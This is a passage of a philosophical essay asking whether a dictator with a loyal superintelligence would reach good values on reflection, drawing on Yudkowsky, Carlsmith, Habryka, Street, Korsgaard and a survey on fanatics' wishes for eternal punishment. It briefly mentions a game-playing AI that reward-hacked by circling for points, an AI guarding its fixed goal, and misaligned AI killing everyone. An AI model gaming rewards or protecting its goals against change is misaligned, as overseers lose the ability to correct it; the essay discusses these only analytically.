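A realist could insist that any sufficiently capable mind that found the moral truth would act on it. But that brings back the problem with premise 6, because a misaligned AI would act on the truth too. The future would then go well whoever won, and the dictator would lose his advantage.

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall welcomes something close to this conclusion. Hall thinks humans became better because they became smarter, and expects AIs to become better than us in the same way. This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI with aims of its own.

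Strong realism also conflicts with premise 1, that the superintelligence does what the ruler wants. If every capable mind acted on the moral truth, an AI could not stay loyal to a tyrant, and it would free the palace servants even if he objected. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could carry out wicked orders accepts that a mind can be far more capable than any human and still not do what is right. They then have to explain why the ruler, who is much less capable, would do what is right.

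Strong realism does little to help the case for human control. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that moral truth moves every capable mind, a 10 percent chance that it moves humans but not AIs, and a 50 percent chance that it moves neither reliably. Only the 10 percent gives them a reason based on moral truth to prefer the dictator to the AI. Raising the 40 percent to 80 would make the future look much better, but it would leave less room for any difference between the two.

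Timing might matter, because a misaligned AI could kill everyone before it discovers ethics, even if the discovery takes only two weeks. But a dictator can also do irreversible harm before he has reflected, and he thinks far more slowly than the AI.

The realist could also argue that human goals are easier to change than an AI's. Bostrom observes that people often let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI with a precise goal would have a reason to protect it. Dung accepts that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AIs but not in humans. Designers usually train an AI to maximize a reward, which can be almost anything. One game-playing system learned to move in circles forever because doing so collected points. This difference is real but may not last, because future AIs may have goals as vague as ours, and a ruler with a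 superintelligence could fix his own values as firmly as he liked.

Another reply is that only beings with feelings can understand the most important moral truths. Parfit thought that what agony is like gives us a reason to avoid it. Perhaps nobody can grasp that reason without having been in pain, just as someone blind from birth may know all the physics of light and not know what red looks like. If so, a machine that felt nothing could predict every reaction to pain and still not understand why pain matters, even though the dictator it serves has felt pain and could understand.

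This argument assumes that the AI has no feelings, and philosophers disagree about that. In the PhilPapers survey, only 3 percent think that some AI systems of the time were conscious, but 39 percent accept or lean toward the view that some future ones will be, and 27 percent lean against it. The argument also assumes that knowing what pain is like is linked to minding when other people feel it. A torturer understands pain well and uses that understanding in his work. So feelings might be necessary for moral understanding but not sufficient for it.

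A realist could instead say that whether a mind finds moral truths depends on where it starts. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), accepts that many possible moral outlooks are internally consistent and compete with our own. Someone who reasons perfectly from bad starting points may only make a bad outlook more consistent. To show that a mind can be reliable by luck, Chappell imagines lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The copy would be a great mathematician even though its brain came about by accident. Evolution may have given humans good moral starting points by a similar accident, and training might not give them to an AI.

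This version of realism does break the symmetry, but it gives up the idea that any good reasoner would find the truth. The ruler may reason carefully and still reach the wrong values because he began from the wrong starting points. He has an advantage over the AI only if he shares the starting points that lead other people to good values. An antirealist can make the same claim about shared human values without mentioning moral truth.

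## Without moral truths, would human beings still converge?

If there are no moral truths, the optimist has to rely on how alike human beings are. A dictator and the people in his prisons may have such similar minds that, with enough knowledge and time, they would come to want similar things.

### What people have in common

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a biological reason to think human minds are alike. Complex biological machinery, such as a wing, depends on many genes working together. A gene that helps only when five others are present is of little use until those five are common. If six such genes each occurred in a tenth of the population, only one individual in a million would have them all. So evolution builds complex machinery from genes that nearly every member of the species already has. Individuals still differ in small ways, such as how smooth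 a bird's feathers are. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of brains, and that this is why people in every known culture feel joy, fear and anger and show them with the same facial expressions.

He didn't claim that people with the same machinery would end up with the same morals. When one reader guessed that the essay was groundwork for a more or less objective human morality, he replied that it wasn't. He told another reader that the principle doesn't hold for ideas people pass on to each other. A ruler's religion and his notion of national honour are such ideas.

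Shared instincts can even lead people to different values. Ducklings instinctively follow the first large moving thing they see, so one follows its mother and another a farmer's boots. Similarly, a universal tendency to love one's own people makes one ruler a Russian patriot and another a Chinese one.

People also differ greatly in how strongly they feel the same emotions. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people cry at a stranger's funeral and others feel almost nothing. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) draws on a disputed popular book to argue that small genetic changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects, even if there has been no time for complex new machinery to evolve. Evolution can also preserve a rare type of person if being rare is an advantage. One reader of Habryka's essay suggests that psychopaths may do well as long as most people don't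 know how to recognise them.

A better argument for convergence is that many moral disagreements rest on mistakes. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Sally and Bob arguing about abortion, which Bob may think is wrong because he believes that God's word decides what is right and that God forbade it. Yudkowsky thinks that accurate knowledge of the universe would destroy Bob's theory of morality, and that Bob would then stop drawing moral conclusions from it. This supports optimism about a ruler whose worst values depend on a false belief, such as the belief that history has chosen his nation to lead the others, but it doesn't apply to anything he wants for its own sake.

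Yudkowsky may have become less hopeful about convergence. In a later passage about AI, which Carlsmith quotes, he writes that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflection could leave it with any of many coherent sets of goals. In the comments on Habryka's essay, one reader says Yudkowsky now seems to disavow the psychological unity of humankind. Another thinks Yudkowsky expects some people to want nothing to exist, because they hate suffering so much more than they like happiness. These comments are second-hand, so it is unclear how far he has changed his mind.

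Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, expects a lot of agreement. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he writes that if the people who build the first superintelligence do it properly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job". Doing it properly means handing the future over to some process that lets morality keep improving. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any modern society to lock in its values, as it would have been for the Romans.

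Soares also guesses that an AI acting on his own extrapolated volition would do nearly the same as one acting on humanity's, perhaps because he would ultimately want the AI to carry out humanity's. But he bases this guess on his concern for fairness and for people's ability to choose their own future. A dictator who has spent thirty years denying people that choice may lack this concern.

### What Habryka claims

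Habryka applies the argument to dictators without relying on moral realism. He expects that most animals and most AI systems would end up with values far from ours if they became wiser and had all they needed, and he grants that humans may "radically diverge from each other too". Still, his best guess is that the vast majority of humans, including those we would call bad, would want a world full of flourishing, fulfilled beings who are happy in specifically human ways and whose stories are interesting in the way human stories are. These beings need not be biologically human, and could be copies of the ruler, his children, or "strange new minds that still carry their spark of humanity".

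Habryka's main evidence is that dictators have ordinary lives and attachments. Putin has friends, and almost certainly loves some people and wishes them well. Habryka thinks he spends most of his days on mundane concerns and finds much the same things beautiful as other people do. If he is patriotic, he wants his country to prosper. (Habryka also argues that hatred would rarely ruin such a future, and that dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power.)

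One critic in the comments asks why a selfish ruler would create a vast civilization when he could keep only a small circle of people around him and save the resources to prolong his own life. One reply is that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, and their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

Habryka's claim doesn't require the ruler to care about strangers. Having friends doesn't show that he would come to, and many people who are devoted to their families care very little about anyone else. But if he populated a thousand planets with his friends' descendants, those planets would still be full of people living human lives. That might be no comfort to strangers alive now, but it would be a far better future than one full of paperclips.

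### Why small differences could matter

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith uses one of Yudkowsky's own arguments to challenge the hope that humans agree closely enough. Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could produce a worthless future. If it had every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might replay a single perfect experience forever. The reasoning is that two sets of values can agree about all familiar cases but disagree about extreme ones, and a superintelligence would look for the most extreme cases it could find.

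Carlsmith asks why this should be a problem for AIs but not for humans. Some of his friends hold moral views that would allow endlessly repeated bliss. If his friends still held these views after reflection, Yudkowsky might find their ideal universe almost as worthless as one made of paperclips.

Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to show how people who agree in ordinary life could want very different futures. On the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, all the lines from Balboa Park to West Oakland follow the same route. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers ordinarily agree that people should give to the poor and not rob them. But if they could rebuild a galaxy, utilitarians might fill it with rats on heroin, and believers with people singing hymns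 inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Disagreement about extreme cases doesn't have to be this bad. Suppose two people score a million possible futures, each person's scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between their scores is 0.9. The first person's favourite will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by his own scoring and about 4.4 by the second person's. The second person would therefore get about nine tenths of the improvement she would get from her own favourite. Carlsmith's worry requires the correlation itself to break down among futures unlike anything people have experienced. He accepts that someone would need to say much more about when and why that happens, but he also calls the idea that humans would converge a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

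If the optimist replies that small differences in values don't matter much, then slightly wrong values in an AI might not matter much either, which would weaken the case for preferring the dictator.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, is more worried about the values people start with. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai argues that many AI researchers imagine everyone approaches morality as philosophers do, as a question they want to work out and may have wrong. Dai thinks that for most people morality is closer to a competition for status, which they win by displaying whatever their group admires. Some groups admire generosity, but Mao's Red Guards admired students who denounced their teachers. If Dai is right, a ruler might use a superintelligence to gain status rather than to ask whether that status was worth having. Dai writes that some futures with aligned AI are in a way more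 frightening than one in which an AI wipes out life.

### The questions reflection leaves open

MacAskill and Moorhouse think even people who agreed on a moral theory could want very different futures. Suppose two rulers both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The best experiences may be ones nobody has had. Without moral truths, no fact about these experiences settles which is worth most. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting shared human preferences to settle it is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

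People who aren't utilitarians face more questions. They may value knowledge or untouched nature as well as happiness, and have to decide how much happiness to give up for them. They also have to decide whether a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Their answers will depend partly on how they reflect. If a simple theory implies something that seems monstrous, some people will give up the theory and others the intuition. Suppose there were ten such questions, and two people had an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each. If their answers were independent, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of agreeing on all ten. In practice the answers are probably related, so people who agreed on the first few would be more likely to agree on the rest.

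MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. People who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may not be after 100 miles. If two people walk in straight lines 5 degrees apart, they will be about 0.9 metres apart after 10 metres and nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. If humans have done very little moral reflection so far, their present agreement may be weak evidence of where a ruler would end up after thinking for a million years.

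The size of the gap depends on how they walk. If they each chose a new direction at random every ten metres, they would typically end up only about a mile apart after 100 miles, because many of their steps would cancel out. If they always walked downhill, they might start miles apart and meet at the same lake. So the walking image shows only that people could diverge. Soares expects people to reach a good outcome from many starting points, much as the downhill walkers reach the lake. One of his critics replies in the comments that there are many lakes, and that no neutral procedure could choose between them. A commenter on Soares's side expects people to converge on whether slavery is wrong but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thinks people can live differently where their tastes differ.

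Some values may be harder to classify, as commenters discuss under *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka. Most people dislike beer at first, but many come to enjoy it if they keep drinking it. People who never acquire the taste don't miss it, and those who do are glad, so reflection could leave either group content. One commenter wonders whether good and evil are acquired tastes too. Another thinks people lose such tastes once they learn they get nothing worthwhile from them. This commenter couldn't stop thinking about a prescribed opioid for a month after first taking it, but eventually stopped wanting it and didn't enjoy the next dose. Many people with addictions never reach that point, although they might with unlimited time and good advice.

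### What existing agreement shows

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what you want matters would both build a hospital. But if each had a galaxy, the first might create minds so uniformly blissful that they hardly wanted anything, and the second might consider those lives almost worthless.

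People also agree because disagreeing would harm them, though it wouldn't harm a ruler with a loyal superintelligence. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981, seems to provide better evidence of convergence. As countries industrialize and later shift to knowledge work, their people tend to care less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression. Most dictatorships now also pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

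But MacAskill and Moorhouse think this trend may be an accident of history. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, or Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread. And if liberal values spread because they made countries richer, they could lose that advantage once machines do all the work. Whether the trend is progress also depends on the standard used to judge it. For utilitarians who think a larger number of happy people is better, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss, because the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

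The survey doesn't even clearly show that countries are becoming more alike. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed its results for 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart overall. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Countries near each other, however, became more similar. These findings are compatible with the general trend, because countries can all move in the same direction while the ones in front move faster. The others might catch up, but forty years of data can't show whether they will.

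Experiments on deliberation test more directly whether discussion brings people together. In 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie assembled about sixty people in Colorado into groups of around six, with liberals from Boulder in some groups and conservatives from Colorado Springs in others. The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a treaty on global warming. Members of the same group came to agree with each other more, but they also became more extreme, so the liberals and conservatives ended up further apart.

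James Fishkin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2019, when they brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The voters discussed five major issues in politically mixed groups, with moderators and balanced briefing materials. The researchers surveyed both the participants and a control group. Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

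So discussion can bring people together or drive them apart, depending on who takes part and how the organisers run it. A ruler can choose whom he talks to, and may prefer people who already agree with him. But both experiments were short and concerned policies, and people may change their minds about policies because they learn new facts rather than because their values change. The experiments therefore give little evidence of what someone would value after a thousand years of thought.

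### Good enough and nearly the best

Much of the evidence for divergence counts against the strong conclusion, that a dictator's future would come close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only against convergence on nearly the best values. Carlsmith says plenty of humans would do much better than paperclips, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live. Habryka defends only the weak conclusion, and says a future based on Putin's extrapolated volition would not be as good for Habryka as one based on his own. Two rulers could disagree forever about which pleasures are best and still both fill their planets with people who are glad to be alive.

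The gap in value between such a future and the best one depends on how value adds up. Someone who thinks that one galaxy of contented people is nearly as good as a billion might see little loss, but the loss might seem almost total to someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good and that some kinds of happiness are worth thousands of times more than others. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. That estimate also covers democracies, where voters could settle on the wrong values too, though people with different values could at least bargain with each other.

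Dai and the other critics who reject the weak conclusion doubt that a ruler's values would be good at all. The argument from shared human nature doesn't answer them by itself, because if evolution gave everyone the capacity for affection and friendship, it also gave everyone the capacity for cruelty, anger and disgust. The optimist has to explain why reflection would strengthen a ruler's love for his friends and weaken his pleasure in his enemies' suffering.

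## Can a cruel ruler reflect perfectly and stay cruel?

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. Philosophers now call him the "ideally coherent Caligula". He has no false beliefs, knows exactly what his victims feel, never contradicts himself, and always finds the most effective way to get what he wants. He has examined his aim as carefully as anyone could, and he still has it. If such a person is possible, even if none has ever lived, then knowing more and reasoning better are not enough to make a ruler kind.

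David Hume's eighteenth-century view of reason suggests that a ruler who stays cruel after perfect reflection need not have overlooked anything, though many people feel that he must have. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought people could use reason to find out what is true and how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want in the first place. A man who tortures a prisoner to find a bomb is making a mistake if the prisoner knows nothing about it, but a man who tortures a prisoner because he likes the screaming has no such false belief to correct.

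Bernard Williams developed Hume's idea in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He uses the example of Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, who hates everything about military life but whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Williams argues that Owen has a reason to enlist only if sound reasoning from something he already cares about could lead him to want to. Caligula's prisoners may likewise insist that he has every reason to stop, but if nothing he cares about would lead him to stop, Williams's view implies that they are wrong.

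People who think reasons depend on desires can still call Caligula a monster, because he is cruel whether or not he has a reason to change. In *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) defends this view of reasons but argues that ethics needs other concepts too.

### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is a general theory of value along these lines. On this view, nothing is valuable independently of what people value, but people can still be wrong about what they have reason to do, because their judgments about reasons have to fit the facts and their other judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of a woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately. If the only way to get there in time is by plane, she has a reason to take one, even if she doesn't know that.

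Sometimes a person's judgments conflict. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout by Selim Berker, takes an example from Street. Beth judges that she should eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also that she should live a long and healthy life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says Beth should follow the deeper judgment, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that more of her other judgments are connected to. Her judgment about living a long and healthy life is deeper, so she should leave the chili alone.

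This rule works well for Beth but could work badly for a ruler's prisoners. Suppose he has organized his career, his friendships and his idea of justice around crushing his rivals, but once felt sorry for an old man in one of his prisons. His pity is the shallow judgment, like Beth's wish for chili, so under the rule he has to give it up.

Berker objects that Street can't derive this rule just from analysing what it is to value something. The rule is a further claim about what people ought to do, and someone could hold instead that the kinder judgment should win. The objection seems right, but it won't help the old man unless the ruler prefers the kinder rule. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that, on Street's theory, someone whose conflicting judgments are equally deep would have no reason to choose either way. A ruler equally attached to mercy and revenge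 might be in that position.

Street's theory implies that the ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, which critics treat as a good reason to reject the theory. Street accepts the implication in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) and argues that such characters seem irrational mostly because we imagine them badly. The title refers to Parfit's man who doesn't mind future pain that falls on a Tuesday. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), a blog post by Richard Yetter Chappell, describes one version of this man that Street considers. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for Tuesday. His earlier self would have to plot against his later self to make sure the operation went ahead.

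That man is clearly in trouble, but only because his preferences change. Similarly, Gibbard's Caligula has no ordinary conscience, but people may imagine that he has one and is trying to ignore it.

Someone can accept that Caligula has reason to torture people without approving of the torture. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends Street and argues that people who condemn Caligula can genuinely disagree with him, even though each side's reasons depend on its own values. Their values may also give them excellent reasons to overthrow him, though they couldn't overthrow him if he had a loyal superintelligence.

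### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to show that Caligula's own values commit him to respecting other people. If she is right, his cruelty is inconsistent with his values, and a cruel ruler who reflected well enough would discover the same inconsistency in himself.

Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need something that counts as a reason. They usually find it in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives the example of Camille, who is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and has obligations that come from each of these identities.

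But Camille could stop caring about being French, or leave Auguste. These identities give her reasons only as long as she endorses them on reflection. Korsgaard argues that they matter only because Camille has to act for reasons, a capacity Korsgaard calls her humanity. So if Camille values anything, she must value her humanity, since nothing would be valuable to her without it. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too. A Mafioso may live by loyalty to his family, but Korsgaard thinks he can't justify what he does by principles that would hold for everyone, so he fails as a rational agent.

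One objection is that something can be necessary for value without being valuable. A surgeon's skill is valuable only because people get ill, but that doesn't make illness good. So Caligula's humanity might not be valuable, even if he couldn't value anything without it.

Korsgaard answers that some standards come from what a thing is. A house that doesn't shelter anybody fails as a house, and in her view a person who doesn't act on universal principles fails as an agent in the same way. David Enoch objects that someone could ask why he should care about being an agent. He might be content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't meet Korsgaard's standards. Caligula could accept that he is a shmagent and still have the power to rule, because his guards would still obey him.

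The step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's is harder to defend. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, and that people share them much as they share a language. She imagines a stranger asking his tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks the tormentor would realize that he would resent it as well as dislike it. If he would resent it, he would think the person hurting him had a reason to stop, so he must admit that he has a reason to stop too.

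That question often gets people to see that they are behaving badly. But Caligula could answer that he would hate being tortured and would fight back, and that his victim has every reason to do the same. A chess player knows that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but she doesn't think this gives her a reason to let him. If Caligula sees other people as opponents, he need not resent what they do to him, and the stranger's question doesn't show that he is inconsistent.

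According to the encyclopedia, some critics think Korsgaard tacitly assumes that humanity really is valuable. If so, her argument depends on a moral truth of the kind she hoped to do without, and Caligula can ignore that truth as he ignores others.

A successful argument of this kind might still not give the optimist everything he wants. Davis, in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, considers a related argument that people must not interfere with others' ability to reason and act, and must help others to have that ability. Davis argues that not interfering matters more than helping. A ruler persuaded by this argument would have to release his prisoners, but might not have to do much to fill the galaxy with flourishing people.

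### Whether a real person could be like this

Michael Smith, who thinks all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, has to say that Caligula isn't fully rational. Smith thinks rational people try to unify their desires. For example, a woman who wants to help her neighbour, her colleague and a lost tourist may realize she wants to help people in general. Caligula seems to draw an arbitrary line, since he avoids his own pain but tries to cause everyone else's.

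The cruel ruler's desires are already about as unified as they could be, because he has a single aim, which is for almost everybody to suffer. If it bothers him that he treats himself differently from others, he could remove the difference by wanting to suffer too. Unity alone doesn't favour kindness, and if full rationality includes caring about others, a ruler won't reach it just by reasoning better.

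A more practical reply is that Caligula is conceivable but not human. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that some possible minds would still want others to suffer, however long they reflected, and claims only that they are rare. This reply has some force because the ruler in question is human, and real people who enjoy cruelty usually also have friends, hobbies and moments of pity. But a ruler can do terrible harm without having cruelty as his only aim, if his cruelty outweighs his pity when the two conflict.

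A ruler may also be able to change himself. Arbital's description of extrapolated volition includes better self-control and a better ability to modify oneself. If he is torn between pity and cruelty, he could use that ability to remove either one. So someone might choose to become an ideally coherent Caligula even if nobody is born that way.

One commenter on Habryka's essay is more hopeful, because a sadist may only want the *feeling* of having power over others. The commenter distinguishes preferences people would drop if they stopped being enjoyable, such as watching films, from those they would keep, such as looking after their children. If cruelty is like watching films, a superintelligence could give the ruler the feeling without any victims. Another commenter replies that the same reasoning could reduce every preference to a wish for a pleasant feeling. The first commenter also would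 rather not risk the world on this argument. Some cruelty does seem to be like watching films, but a ruler who hates the general who betrayed him wants that general to suffer, and may not accept a convincing simulation instead.

### Who sets the standards

People who doubt that a dictator would arrive at good values can argue that his reflection may never lead him away from his own values and standards, because it depends on them at every stage. They don't need to claim that a ruler like Caligula could reflect perfectly and stay cruel.

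A cruel ruler begins his reflection with what he already wants. A new fact changes his plans only if it bears on something he cares about. He may be interested to learn that a canal will take ten years longer without forced labour. But learning that forced labour breaks up families will matter to him only if he cares about those families, or about something their unhappiness affects.

He also judges arguments by his own standards. If he thinks compassion is a weakness, he may treat any growth in his own compassion as damage. He can revise this view only if something else he believes or wants gives him a reason to. A ruler who admires honesty might notice that he has been lying to himself about why he despises compassion, but another ruler might have no such conflict.

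Finally, the ruler can protect the values he doesn't want to lose. The post *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler receiving perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind, one after the other. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that the Jews didn't cause the things he blamed on them, and he gives up his antisemitism. If the self-control comes first, he realizes that learning might change his values, and he fixes his Nazi ideals so that nothing he learns later can alter them.

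One commenter reasonably objects that if Hitler hated the Jews only because of false beliefs about what they did, he would have no reason to make his hatred permanent. The post's author replies that Hitler might also enjoy feeling superior, and so keep hating them after losing his original reasons.

Another commenter argues that someone who refuses to learn hasn't had his volition extrapolated at all. That may be true by definition, but if the ruler can stop the process, people are still at risk from what he does next.

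A third defence is that the AI should consider every order in which Hitler could learn things and change himself, and act only on what the results have in common. Wherever the Nazi and reformed versions of him disagreed, this would block the reformed version's wishes as well as the Nazi's. The ruler would also first have to accept this restriction.

Perhaps few people would want to freeze their values completely. One commenter thinks it would be strange and foolish, especially with a superintelligence available to give advice. Another replies that religious people might do it to make sure they never lose their faith. This second commenter would prefer a milder safeguard, in which their future self has to convince their present self before removing certain limits. Someone else suggests trying each major change for a while, then going back and letting the unchanged self decide whether to make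 it permanent.

These are sensible precautions for a decent person. The commenters worry that thousands of small changes, each seeming reasonable at the time, could gradually turn someone into a psychopath. But a cruel ruler could use the same precautions to stop himself from gradually becoming kind. If he spent a week caring about his prisoners, his old self would then read the records and decide whether to let it happen again.

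### Two rulers

Suppose the rulers of two neighbouring countries, Arvia and Belmark, each put their own nation first. Either might be the first to control a superintelligence. They have quarrelled for years over a river valley. Each believes that the other is planning an invasion, that his own people will go hungry without the valley's farmland, and that his ancestors settled it first.

The facts could settle most of this quarrel. The archives show that neither country plans to invade. A superintelligence can grow food almost anywhere, so nobody needs the farmland. The oldest skeletons in the valley are equally related to both peoples. The rulers may now wonder why they cared so much about the valley.

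But each still wants his own nation to come first. Suppose 4 billion galaxies are within reach. Both rulers could be satisfied with 2 billion each if they only wanted plenty for their nations, but no division will satisfy them both if each wants his nation to be greater than the other. Say that each ruler scores a division by subtracting the other nation's galaxies, in billions, from his own nation's. If Arvia gets everything, its ruler scores 4 and Belmark's scores minus 4. If they split the galaxies equally, both score 0. The two scores always add up to zero, so any change that pleases one ruler displeases the other by the same amount. The rulers can therefore agree on every fact and still want opposite things.

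The rulers of Arvia and Belmark may have almost identical minds, but "my nation" means Arvia to one and Belmark to the other. A superintelligence could tell Arvia's ruler that he would have loved Belmark if he had been born forty kilometres further east. Some people would find this unsettling and start to care less about nations. But he would also have had different children if he had married someone else, and parents who realize this don't usually love their children any less. He could feel the same way about his country without being mistaken. He would need some wish to be impartial before he gave up his patriotism because it was an accident of birth, and he may not have one.

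An optimist can accept all this and still expect a good future from either ruler if the winner mainly wants his nation to prosper. But if he wants it to be greater than other nations, he may want to keep some of them around and make sure they stay poor.

### Selfishness without cruelty

A ruler can cause great suffering without enjoying it. He might want to turn a moon into a private lake, even though a million people live there and don't want to leave. He has nothing against them and would be just as pleased if the moon were empty, but he wants the lake more than he cares about their homes.

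This ruler is much easier to imagine than Caligula. Nearly everyone puts themselves and their families ahead of strangers to some extent. Plenty of people go on holiday knowing that the money could have saved a stranger's life, and they aren't confused about the facts. The moon ruler differs from them mainly in how little he cares about strangers and how much he can take. As Walden explains Street's position, there are no grounds for saying that a person who doesn't care about someone else's suffering has a reason to ease it, unless something else he values gives him one.

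Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, challenges the common idea that reason tells people to satisfy their own desires as fully as possible. Aiming at the greatest overall satisfaction for oneself is different from taking the means to one's ends, and it needs its own defence. So the ruler can't claim that selfishness is the rational policy and that generous people are fools. But he can keep his plans for the lake without claiming this, because he can be selfish without making a mistake that he would recognize.

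Selfishness therefore needs much less than cruelty to survive reflection, but it is also less dangerous. A selfish ruler would take another moon instead if he liked it just as much and nobody lived there, while a cruel ruler like Caligula would choose the one with people on it.

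## How common are hatreds that would survive reflection, and how much harm could they do?

Gibbard invented his Caligula to test a theory, but some real people also want others to suffer. David Althaus and co-authors give some evidence of how many in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), which argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with loyal AIs rather than from misaligned AIs. They surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions.

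Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that, if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that they would create a system that makes "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" if they could, and the third was that the world should have such a system. They also chose how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, from "not at all" to "forever", and estimated what share of humanity deserves such pain forever.

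Althaus and colleagues counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" and put the deserving share of humanity at 1 percent (about 80 million people) or more. For the statement about hell, 11 to 14 percent of participants in the US, the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Figures for the other two statements were slightly lower. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so belief in hell can't be the whole explanation.

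Many of the answers were careless or confused. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 percent agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani participants had passed the checks. People who take online surveys for money earn more if they hurry, and the researchers suspect that many took the statement as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. The samples also don't represent whole countries.

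Even a careful answer shows only what someone wants now. A believer might want a hell because he thinks God does, and change his mind if he lost his faith. Someone else might want it as a deterrent, which a ruler with a loyal superintelligence wouldn't need. But one commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* thinks a zealot may come to want hell for its own sake, as part of his idea of a just world, and would then still want it if he stopped believing in God.

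The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy about torturing Hitler, in which every moment feels like an eternity in hell. He insists he would never want to act on it, which Althaus and colleagues attribute to what he knows about the causes of human behaviour. Knowledge can therefore lead someone to reject a wish for revenge that he still feels. But Althaus and colleagues also point out that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey question. The hell survey is therefore better evidence about rulers who act on their first impulse than about rulers who reflect.

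### Why fanatics might not change their minds

Althaus and colleagues describe fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Fanatics are so dangerous because they combine all three traits. A Nazi who doubted his racial theories might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence would do much less harm. The researchers estimate that fanatics were responsible for 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800.

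They give several reasons to expect fanatics to keep their values after reflection. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the whole truth may see no point in learning more. Extrapolated volition is also meant to make people more like who they wish they were, and a fanatic may wish he were more devout and less pitying.

Fanatics may also try to make the world fit their beliefs instead of changing their beliefs to fit the world. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. A fanatic with a superintelligence could build the heaven and hell that his scriptures describe. The researchers accept that most believers would consider this blasphemous, and they know of no serious theologian who has proposed it.

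Finally, the truth could be very painful for the autocrat. Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who gains control of a superintelligence in 2040. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his interests might spare him this by making the world match his faith.

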